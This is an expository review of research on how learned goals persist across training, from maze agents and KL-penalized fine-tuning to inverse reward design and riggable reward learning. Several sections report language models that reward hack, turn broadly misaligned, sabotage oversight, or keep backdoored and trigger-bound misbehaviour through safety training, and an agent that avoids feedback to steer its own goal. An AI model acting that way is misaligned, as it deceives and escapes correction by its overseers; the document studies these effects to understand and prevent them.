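A CoinRun agent keeps its goal after learning has stopped. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent would also keep an earlier goal while it went on learning. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a blue diamond. An agent received 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. They trained one agent on each of 12 objects for 3 million steps, then trained copies of these agents for another 3 million steps on a red or black object. This added 96 agents to the original 12, for a total of 108.

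The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 episodes for each pair. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that the agents had never seen as goals. The agents had not been trained to choose between two objects, so their choices might have been erratic.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used the Elo system, which rates chess players, to score each object for each agent. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's choices in the rest. Leaving out near ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of cases. This figure comes from a larger set of almost 300 agents, some of which had trained with a second object in the maze that earned no reward. It shows that an agent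 chooses much as it would if it had a stable ranking of objects, but it doesn't measure how well the agent's training history predicts that ranking.

Goals learned in the first stage of training lasted through the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses learned to value crosses, but it still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds that an agent trained only on red crosses lacked. The two-stage agents as a group showed the same pattern.

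If the two goals had a feature in common, the first stage also affected what the agent learned in the second. An agent that trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features at a rate proportional to

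1 − τ · V,

among other factors, where V is the object's present value and τ is a constant. Once V reaches 1/τ, the agent pursues the object well enough that there is nothing more to gain, and learning stops.

Suppose 1/τ is 10, all values start at 0, and the values for colour and shape update at the same rate. Training on a red diamond raises red and diamond to 5 each. When training on red crosses begins, a red cross is already worth 5 because it is red. Training then adds the remaining 5, split equally between red and cross, so red ends at 7.5 and cross at only 2.5.

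| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 7.5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food. The last two rows also show why the order of training matters when the goals share a feature, as Brown and Young found with their agents.

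In this simplified version, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses values a red diamond at 12.5 and a red cross at 10. It would prefer the diamond, even though only crosses had earned it any reward for the last 3 million steps. Training on crosses raised the value of red, which made diamonds more attractive, and the agent couldn't learn to avoid diamonds because none were present.

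Brown and Young's full model lets some features learn faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. They fitted it to most of the agents and used it to predict the choices of the rest from their training history. Its average error was 0.153, on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 0 and a uniform guess scores 0.368. A version given only the last stage of training scored 0.207, so information about the first stage improves the predictions. A version given both stages but not their order scored 0.155, almost as good as the full model. The order effects are real, but they account for only a small part of the differences between agents.

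The agents all had the same kind of network and learned by the same method, and each training sequence used only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that other seeds might have given some agents different preferences, although averages over many sequences should be less sensitive to the seed. Shape influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did, while Langosco's agent seemed to follow colour. This may be partly because shrinking the image in the original maze made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

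The second stage of training starts with the parameters from the first, and another 3 million steps of learning did not remove the goal they encode. This is evidence against a simple contrast in which rewards last and starting points fade. Wiewiora's starting estimates fade only because the agent keeps trying every action. Brown and Young's agents also kept learning, but mazes with only a red cross gave them no evidence about diamonds. According to the model, adding a blue diamond to the maze during training on red crosses would change this. Each step towards the diamond would delay the reward, so training would lower the values of blue and diamond for as long as the agent was still likely to choose them.

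## Language models: pretrained behaviour as a prior and reward training as evidence

The maze agents carried a goal from one stage of training into the next. Language models also learn in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Its developers then fine-tune it, often using rewards from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. They commonly also penalize the model for moving away from its pretrained behaviour, and a larger penalty should preserve more of that behaviour.

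### The best policy under a penalty

Let π0(x) be the probability that the pretrained model gives answer x, π(x) the probability that the model in training gives it, and r(x) the reward for it. The recipe maximizes

E[ r(x) ] − β · KL(π, π0), with x drawn from π.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(x)/π0(x) ) over the answers of the model in training. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The constant β sets how much reward the model must gain to justify a given departure. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

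π\*(x) = π0(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for any β. The reward and the penalty are averages over the same answers, so they combine into −β times the average of

log[ π(x) / ( π0(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) ) ].

The denominator equals Z·π\*(x), so the objective is β·log Z − β·KL(π, π\*). Training cannot change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximises the objective.

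Suppose a pretrained model gives one of two answers, the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and the rewards are 0 and 1. The reward multiplies the odds in favour of the second answer by e^(1/β):

| β | Factor applied to the odds | Share of second answers at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

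At β = 0.5, a model that always gave the second answer would earn a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 1.15, for a total of −0.15. The pretrained model scores 0.10, and a model that gives the second answer 45 per cent of the time scores 0.25. Without the penalty, the best policy gives only the answer with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite many experiments in which reward training made a model's text less fluent and more repetitive.

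### The reward as evidence of fixed weight

The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule. Korbak and colleagues read π0 as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence. Lowering both rewards in the example by 1, to −1 and 0, leaves π\* unchanged and makes the two factors 0.135 and 1 at β = 0.5. These factors can then be read as likelihoods, the probabilities that a judge approves the first and second answers. If the pretrained model keeps answering until the judge approves, it will end on the second answer 45 per cent of the time. The target of penalized reward training is therefore the pretrained model's distribution over answers, conditional on the judge's approval.

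This prior is over answers, not hypotheses about the world, and a mistaken reward acts as misleading evidence. If the judge likes flattery, the trained model will flatter more, because the formula doesn't correct for the judge's preference.

The evidence also has a fixed weight. In the bandit, each pull added evidence, so the prior's influence shrank towards zero. Here, longer training only brings the model closer to π\*. At β = 0.5 the second answer's share settles at 45 per cent, and the original odds of nine to one keep their full effect. A developer who wants to outweigh them can lower β, or train again with the trained model as the new π0. With the same reward and β = 0.5, a second round raises the share to 86 per cent and a third to 98 per cent, exactly the shares that a single round would give with β divided by two and by three. An answer with a pretrained probability of zero stays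 at zero in every round.

Real training only approximates this optimum, partly because a network may be unable to represent π\*. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their reading does not yet explain some regularities in how reward grows during training. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. Training that relies on early stopping has no fixed optimum to settle at, so continuing it could further erode the prior.

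### How easily fine-tuned behaviour gives way

If pretrained behaviour still influences a model after fine-tuning, a little training in the opposite direction might bring it back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward. They trained two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the largest number of safe examples behaved best at first, but they deteriorated fastest and ended up worse than the others. The decline then levelled off, which they interpret as a sign that the models were already close to their pretrained behaviour. They found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. The early drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

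The paper's explanation is the difference in the amount of data. It derives a theorem in which a small amount of new training worsens a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much text as the safety training, new training would worsen the fit to the safety examples roughly 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining text. In terms of the bandit, pretraining is a prior worth a very large number of observations.

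The theorem assumes that the data follow a particular distribution, which Ji and colleagues have not confirmed. The unsafe examples also teach unsafe answers directly, so a falling score does not by itself show that the model is returning to its pretrained behaviour. In another experiment, which used no opposing examples, they saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each on the others' answers. Answers from earlier versions were always easier to learn, as measured by training loss, though the difference ranged from substantial (0.167 against 0.235) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721).

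### When a rewarded exploit spreads

Pretraining also affects what else a model learns when it is trained on a particular behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. They trained the model by imitation, but reward training can have similar effects.

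Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored. They taught models about such exploits, in the prompt or through extra training documents, then rewarded them for passing automatic tests on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where the exploits worked. The models learned to use the exploits and also became misaligned in other evaluations, including tests of sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

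In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers about code, health, law or car maintenance, and found significant broad misalignment in many of these areas. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than an example answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on something already in the model from pretraining.

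Their analysis of GPT-4o supports this. In pretraining text, one internal feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. This feature was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. On their account, narrow training on bad answers makes the model more likely to write as such a character, so it also shows the character's other habits.

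Reward hacking does not always lead to misalignment this broad. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, and it scored 0 per cent on their main test of misalignment, although it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Attempts to repeat Anthropic's result with open models have produced reliable reward hacking but inconsistent misalignment, or almost none.

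The hacking itself may also depend on an explicit request. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that after fine-tuning on one set of exploits, Qwen models used unfamiliar exploits more often only when explicitly prompted to hack, while GPT-OSS models did so even without such a prompt.

### The same behaviour with a different explanation

If fine-tuning changes which character a model writes as, the explanation for a behaviour should matter as well as the behaviour. Suppose, with invented figures, that pretraining leaves the model with a probability of 1 per cent that the assistant it is writing as is malicious. A malicious assistant gives unrequested insecure code 90 per cent of the time and a well-meaning one 5 per cent. Each training example of insecure code then multiplies the odds of malice by 18, so the probability rises to 15 per cent after one example and 77 per cent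 after two. If the user instead asks for insecure code to show to a class, and either kind of assistant would comply 90 per cent of the time, the code is not evidence of malice and the probability stays at 1 per cent.

Betley and colleagues found something like this when they kept the insecure code but changed the users' messages to request it for a legitimate purpose. The trained models showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions. Developers use this effect in inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that such prompts reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in MacDiarmid's reward training, and that Anthropic has begun to use the method in training its Claude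 models.

Small changes in the wording of a training prompt can matter. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Daniel Tan and colleagues almost completely prevented the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by using training prompts that mentioned malice. Prompts that mentioned only being evil worked somewhat less well. In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Nevan Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly a prompt elicits the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it suppresses that behaviour afterwards. This fits the arithmetic above, because a prompt that already makes the behaviour likely leaves less for training to change.

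But part of the benefit comes from tying the behaviour to the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with a system prompt instructing it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. They then asked the resulting models for their names, using the answer format of the 90 examples. Without a system prompt, seven of the ten models answered "Hitler" at most 1 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent on average for models trained without the instruction. When they restored the training prompt, the rate was nearly 100 per cent. It also rose substantially in some models under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even under an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. With a different training prompt, only close variants brought the persona back, so these figures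 may not carry over to other cases.

*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* repeats seven earlier set-ups and argues that some of the measured benefit of inoculation prompting depends on the training prompt being absent. The repetitions used weaker models and one random seed per result.

The training prompt becomes a weaker trigger for misaligned answers when the training is closer to MacDiarmid's. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When the model learned from its own false answers, as it would in reward training, it later gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6 per cent of the time under exactly the same prompt, compared with 21.6 per cent when it learned from another model's answers. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning behind each answer cut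 the rate from 6.3 to 3.1 per cent. None of these experiments used full reinforcement learning, so the size of the remaining effect there is uncertain.

These experiments give mixed evidence about what the models learned. A model that exploits a flawed test might have the goal of passing it, a habit that certain contexts set off, or a belief that its users want the exploit. The benefit of a permissive prompt fits the third explanation, because it suggests that the model's interpretation of the request matters. But when a model adopts an unexpected character that the prompt forbids, this looks more like a habit attached to certain words than a belief about what users want. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result after tying unsafe behaviour to an invented word. Prompts that negated the training prompt, or replaced the invented word with English synonyms,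 often still brought the behaviour back.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined the hidden states of two Qwen2.5 models. Prompts brought back a suppressed behaviour more strongly when they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training, and this similarity predicted the effect better than any similarity in the text. This is a correlation, and the internal state could encode a habit's trigger or a belief about the situation. To check for a goal, a researcher would have to change what the exploit achieves. If the exploit no longer passed the test, a model with a habit would keep using it, whereas a model with the goal of passing would look for another way to pass.

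### Whether later training removes a disposition

Wang and colleagues found that further training could quickly reverse emergent misalignment. They started with a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers on their standard test to 0.1 per cent, a single ambiguous case. Using 120 examples of correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5 per cent. After more training of each kind, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the health training had suppressed the broader misalignment more thoroughly than the habit of writing insecure code that led to it.

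Dubiński and colleagues looked for misalignment that such training might miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. On eight standard questions unrelated to code, the model appeared almost fully aligned. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code training, 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt. The misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions, so the later training had removed most of the disposition but not all of it.

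Mixing the benign examples with the bad ones hid much more of the misalignment. After a single round of training on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent benign conversation, GPT-4o's answers were misaligned less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the plain questions but 22.3 per cent of the time under the Python prompt. The benign examples were all conversation, so nothing in the mixture trained the model to stop misbehaving in coding contexts.

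Much of the earlier behaviour can also remain after reward training. MacDiarmid and colleagues took models that had learned to reward-hack and gave them further safety training, using human feedback and conversational prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this eliminated misalignment in conversational tests, but up to 70 per cent of the misalignment remained in some tests where the models carried out tasks on their own. Similarly, the maze agents kept their preference for diamonds because their second stage of training contained no diamonds.

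The penalized-reward formula predicts the same thing, because in any context where all answers earn the same reward, the reward factor cancels and π\* equals π0. After several stages of training, π0 is whatever behaviour the previous stage left. Real networks carry some learning over from one context to another, which is why correct health advice helped a model trained on insecure code.

Dispositions that researchers build in on purpose can be harder to remove. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024), cited by Dubiński and colleagues, trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. Under some conditions, the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke it.

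### Facts and aims in the prompt

A prompt can give a language model new information without further training, and it can readily change the values the model expresses. This is not what we would expect if the contrast between priors and rewards carried over directly, because information in a prompt would then change what a model treats as true more readily than what it pursues. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), models had to state which of two countries they preferred while writing, for example, a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. The kind of writing affected their choices far more than rewording the request did. The test of rewording alone used 63,000 choices by Llama 3.3 for each version.

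*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) likewise found that describing a situation moved a model's expressed values in a consistent direction. This effect does not require instruction training, since *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) observed it in a base version of Qwen2.5. The same paper tested prompts for and against particular values on a range of models. Most shifted in the expected direction, but some results showed small reversals. For instance, Qwen3-Max scored 0.17 points lower on universalism with a prompt favouring it than with a neutral prompt, on a six-point scale.

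But a stated preference may not be an aim. A model that names its favourite country in a Reddit post may only be predicting what such a post would say. In that case, the prompt supplies a fact about the situation, and the model's parameters, which the prompt cannot change, determine the response. Similarly, the learned reward in Random ABC gave different outputs as the agent's history changed, but its rule stayed the same.

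Comparing how a model responds to corrections about facts and about aims would require an experiment that makes both corrections in the same model. A researcher could start with a model that has learned to exploit a flawed test. In one condition, the researcher would tell it that the exploit no longer passes the test. In the other, the researcher would tell it that the exploit still passes but the developers do not want it used. A model that gave up the exploit only in the first condition would resemble the courier, which responds to news about the roads but not to being told that its bonus is a mistake. A model that gave up the exploit in both conditions might have believed all along that the developers approved, or it might have a stronger habit of following instructions.

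## Treating the stated reward as evidence about the goal

Slow trips give the courier no evidence that its five-point bonus for the bridge is wrong. A designer can change this by giving the agent a prior over what the designer might want and having it treat the written reward as an observation. The agent can then be wrong about its goal, just as it can be wrong about the roads, and evidence can correct it.

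### A terrain missing from the training maps

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea with the example of Alice, an engineer who builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, tests it on maps with no other terrain, and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. Then the robot comes to a field of lava. Alice never thought about lava, so the value her reward assigns to it is arbitrary, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

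The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it makes the robot behave well on the training map by her real standards. Let w\* be the weights she really puts on each terrain, w̃ the weights she wrote, and M the training map. A robot that pursues w̃ on M crosses some average number of squares of each terrain, and φ̃ is the list of those numbers. Then

P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp( β · w\*·φ̃ ).

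The product w\*·φ̃ is the true value of the robot's behaviour, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w\* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w\*) · exp( β · w\*·φ̃ ) / Z(w\*).

Z(w\*) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written. Without it, weights that valued every route highly would seem well supported, even though under those weights Alice would have no reason to prefer the reward she wrote to any other.

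The training map has no lava, so the lava count is zero in φ̃ and would have been zero under any other reward. The weight on lava therefore drops out of the formula, and its posterior equals its prior, though the robot has learned something about grass. The robot then samples possible weights from the posterior and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Some of those weights may make lava very bad, so the robot drives around it.

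In simulations, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still did about as well when Alice's reward was a direct function of those numbers, but much worse when her reward depended on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find weights on the 50 numbers that would match routes planned from the labels, which is harder because the labels are not a weighted sum of the numbers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

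The courier example shows what the formula can and can't do with a mistaken bonus. Suppose the courier considers three things its designer might value, all equally likely at first. The designer could have written a reward that led over the bridge or one that led through the market, and β is 1. On the old roads, the bridge took ten minutes and the market twelve.

| What the designer might value | Chance of writing a reward that leads over the bridge | Posterior |
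|---|---|---|
| Short trips only | 88% | 46% |
| Short trips, plus 5 points for using the bridge | 99.9% | 52% |
| Short trips, minus 5 points for using the bridge | 5% | 2% |

The written reward is strong evidence against a dislike of the bridge, but it hardly helps distinguish the first two possibilities, because the bridge was the right choice at the time under both. If the courier now maximizes its average reward over the three possibilities, it acts as if the bonus were about 2.5 points. That bonus still outweighs the two extra minutes during the roadworks.

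Planning for the worst case doesn't settle which route the courier should take either, because the answer depends on the baseline used to measure rewards. In raw points, the bridge might score as little as −19 and the market always scores −12, so the courier goes through the market. Compared with the courier's old trips, the bridge is 4 points worse whatever the designer values, while the market might be 7 points worse, so the courier stays on the bridge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines in their own worlds and found that using behaviour on the training map as the baseline worked best. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

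When the bonus was the goal, no later evidence could correct the courier. Treating the bonus as evidence makes correction possible, though it still depends on that later evidence arriving.

Treating the stated reward as evidence also conflicts with the work on optimal rewards, where a designer deliberately gives a limited agent a "wrong" reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the designer is the limited one. If Sorg's half-blind forager treated its odd reward as evidence, it might correctly conclude that its designer valued worms, plan for worms directly, and lose the help that the odd reward gave it. But it would also stop favouring neglected actions once an engineer gave it a camera.

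### A separate reward for each environment

Suppose the courier's designer writes a second reward, for a morning with roadworks, and this reward leads the courier through the market. Under the same assumptions, the probability that the designer values only short trips rises from 46 to 89 per cent, and the courier takes the market route even if it plans with the average.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, turned this into a way of designing rewards. Designers usually adjust a single reward until it works in every test environment, and a change that fixes one environment often spoils another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate reward w̃ᵢ for each environment Mᵢ and combine them:

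P(w\* | all the rewards) ∝ P(w\*) · P(w̃₁ | w\*, M₁) · P(w̃₂ | w\*, M₂) · …

Each stated reward is another observation, as each pull was in the bandit. Multiplying the likelihoods of the stated rewards assumes that the designer's errors in different environments are independent.

They tested the method on 30 people who set rewards for grid worlds and 60 who set them for a simulated robot arm moving near a person, a table and a vase. Everyone wrote both separate rewards and a single reward, adjusting the weights with sliders. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time, and participants rated it 84.6 per cent higher for ease of use. The combined reward also had 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments. Separate rewards still did better when the researchers applied the same Bayesian inference to the single rewards, which suggests that the gain came at least partly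 from dividing the task.

The gains were smaller in further tests with grid worlds, at 25.7 per cent less time and 43.6 per cent less regret. The method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. It helped less with all five, because the designer still had to weigh every terrain at once, and with two, because the task was already easy. Ratner and colleagues showed participants the route the robot should take, so the studies measured how well people turn a known aim into numbers, which is easier than deciding what the aim should be.

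### What the agent cannot revise

An agent that treats its stated reward as evidence about the goal updates its beliefs about that goal by a fixed rule. The designer has to specify the possible goals, the prior over them and the formula that connects each goal to the reward a person with that goal would write. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) calls its assumptions about the true reward minimal, but they still include a prior and a feasible way to compute the posterior.

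These choices affect what the agent learns. With β at 0.1 instead of 1, the courier would put the chance that its designer dislikes the bridge at 26 per cent instead of 2 per cent. If the true goal is not on the list, no evidence can lead the agent to it, as with the bandit agent that considered only two wrong rates. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot's features are the red, green and blue values of each square's colour, and probably no weighting of them would match what Alice wants.

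Systematic errors are harder to detect. Suppose the courier's designer adds a bonus for the bridge in every environment out of habit. The agent would count ten such rewards as ten independent pieces of evidence and become nearly certain that the designer values bridges, even though all ten repeat the same mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their simple error model leaves out such biases.

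Such a rule can rest on strong assumptions. The model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as unknown to the agent and the written one as an approximation, but it assumes that the written reward is independent of the environment given the true reward. The courier's bonus would not fit this model, since the designer added it only because the bridge used to be quick.

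The best reply to this objection is that some fixed rules stay true longer than others. An agent can't learn without some standard it hasn't learned, so Batali and Grundy's argument applies here too. But the rule "my designer's rewards worked where the designer tested them" is likely to outlast "the bridge is worth five points", because roadworks make the second out of date but not the first.

### An agent that chooses its own evidence

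Alice finished writing her reward before the robot set off, so the robot couldn't affect it. But an agent that asks questions or receives feedback while it works can affect what it learns about its goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and adopts the first answer. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1, because banking is easier. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask, and it does best by asking the mother.

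They define two conditions that limit such steering. Let h be the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let e(h) be the average reward function the agent believes in after h. The learning process is unriggable if the expected value of e(h),

Σ P(h | π) · e(h), summed over the histories h,

is the same for every policy π, from the start and from any later point. The agent's actions may then change what it learns, but not on average. The bandit agent's estimates had the same martingale property.

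The stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. In that case, the environment μ determines the probability of each reward function R, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over the environments μ.

If the child knows that its parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one, the process is uninfluenceable, because either parent's answer reveals the same fact. If the four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, because each parent has an even chance of saying "banker". But the child can still influence the result. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", no fact about the world determines which career is right, and the answer depends on which parent the child asks.

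An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win for its side. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two goals without changing sides. Each goal remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that with a large enough set of possible environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average rewards.

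A riggable process can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1 point under either goal. The child still asks her, because it then scores 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor, even though asking the father would have given a higher score under either goal.

The researchers also trained agents in a small grid world, where asking a parent meant walking to a particular square and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Until the agent asked one of them, it considered banking and medicine equally likely goals. It learned not to ask and went straight for the banker's money. This earned 4.9 by its own estimate, but −0.1 by the reward for doctors.

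The proposed remedy ties the goal to something the agent cannot change. An agent told to maximize whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If the instruction refers instead to the reward that someone would have written if nobody had turned the agent on, nothing the agent writes affects the goal. In the grid world, the default policy was to walk to the mother, and the goal was defined as whatever she would say under that policy. The agent then had no reason to avoid the question, and when both parents would say "doctor", it went straight to the doctor's square and earned 0.9.

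*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) presents related techniques that let a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change the event's probability. But Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, a designer has to decide many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

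### Goals that no observation can separate

An agent that tries to learn its true reward may still get no evidence about it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent with two hypotheses about its reward. Under one it should always take the first action, and under the other always the second. The agent never perceives the reward, and its other observations are the same under both hypotheses. If its prior favours the first hypothesis by 60 to 40, it takes the first action forever. If the second hypothesis is true, it never earns any reward, although it estimates that it earns 0.6 of the reward at every step.

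Alice's robot is in the same position as the bandit agent with the possibly faulty counter. However many maps it crosses, its own observations cannot show whether she minds lava. It could learn that lava melts its wheels, but only Alice can supply evidence about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect that the agent will need to ask the designer follow-up questions, although asking them could give it the kind of influence that Armstrong and colleagues warn about.

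Kosoy proposes to exclude goals of this kind by requiring that the reward depend only on differences that would show up in the agent's observations under some course of action. Kosoy proves that for every such reward that meets a mild continuity condition, there is an experiment whose average result is the reward of the state in which the experiment began. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight may not know which metal is heavier, but it can weigh one of each.

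Running the experiment may set back the goal. Kosoy imagines a machine that makes paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look, but doing so ruins the paperclips, so it has to work mostly without looking. Kosoy's definition also rules out some reasonable goals. A bodyguard robot might have to destroy itself to save a person. If it observes nothing afterwards, it can't distinguish a world in which the person lives from one in which the person dies, so the two must have the same reward.

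### Strong priors and absolute prohibitions

A designer who is confident about part of the goal can give the agent a strong prior about it or forbid an action outright. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, draft dated November 2026) compares the two in a formal model. A population of identical agents repeatedly faces a situation where completing a task conflicts with a rule of conduct, such as a request to share a confidential document. Each time, humans reward either completing the task or observing the rule, and the reward is the same for every agent. Agents that took the rewarded action leave m copies, and the others leave none.

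If humans reward the task with probability p and a share f of the agents completes it, the population's average logarithmic growth is

log m + p · log f + (1 − p) · log(1 − f).

Growth is highest when f, the share of agents that complete the task, equals p, the share of the time that humans reward it. If humans reward the task 80 per cent of the time, 80 per cent of the agents should complete it. A single agent would do better by always completing it, but a population in which every agent did so would vanish the first time humans rewarded the rule instead. Brennan and colleagues measure regret as the shortfall from the highest possible growth.

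The agents don't know p. They start with a Beta prior and complete the task with a probability equal to their current estimate of p. Suppose the designer believes that humans never reward the task in this situation and installs the prior Beta(1, b), which counts b imaginary cases in favour of the rule. A prohibition is the limit in which b is infinite. The table combines the results for a designer who is right with those for one who is wrong because humans reward the task 5 per cent of the time. A violation is a forbidden completion of the task by one monitored agent.

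| Prior | Designer right: expected violations in 139 encounters | Designer wrong: regret after 100 encounters | Designer wrong: chance that a group of 100 agents survives 139 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 4.52 | 0.005 | 92% |
| b = 100 | 0.87 | 0.010 | 31% |
| b = 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| b = 1,000,000 | 0.00014 | 0.41 | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | no survivors after the first rewarded task | 0.1% |

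Their Proposition 8 applies when the designer is wrong. For any finite b, the population survives and its expected regret falls to zero as evidence accumulates. But after any fixed number of encounters, the expected regret grows without limit as b increases. A regret of 0.18 means that the population grows about 16 per cent less per encounter than it could. Under a prohibition, every agent refuses, so the first rewarded task, which comes after 20 encounters on average, eliminates them all.

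The proposition assumes an infinitely divisible population, in which even a tiny probability of completing the task leaves some survivors. In the last column, the population is finite and is restored to 100 agents after each encounter. With b at 10,000, usually none of the 100 completes the task when humans first reward it, and the population dies out almost as surely as under a prohibition. The agents could in principle revise a prior this strong, but they seldom survive long enough to do so.

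Brennan and colleagues also test a prior that puts 99 per cent on "humans never reward the task" and spreads the rest evenly over all other rates. A single rewarded task rules out the first hypothesis. With this prior, expected violations are only 0.010 if the designer is right, and regret is 0.007 if the designer is wrong. But the agents almost always refuse until the first rewarded task, so the group of 100 survives only 4 per cent of the time.

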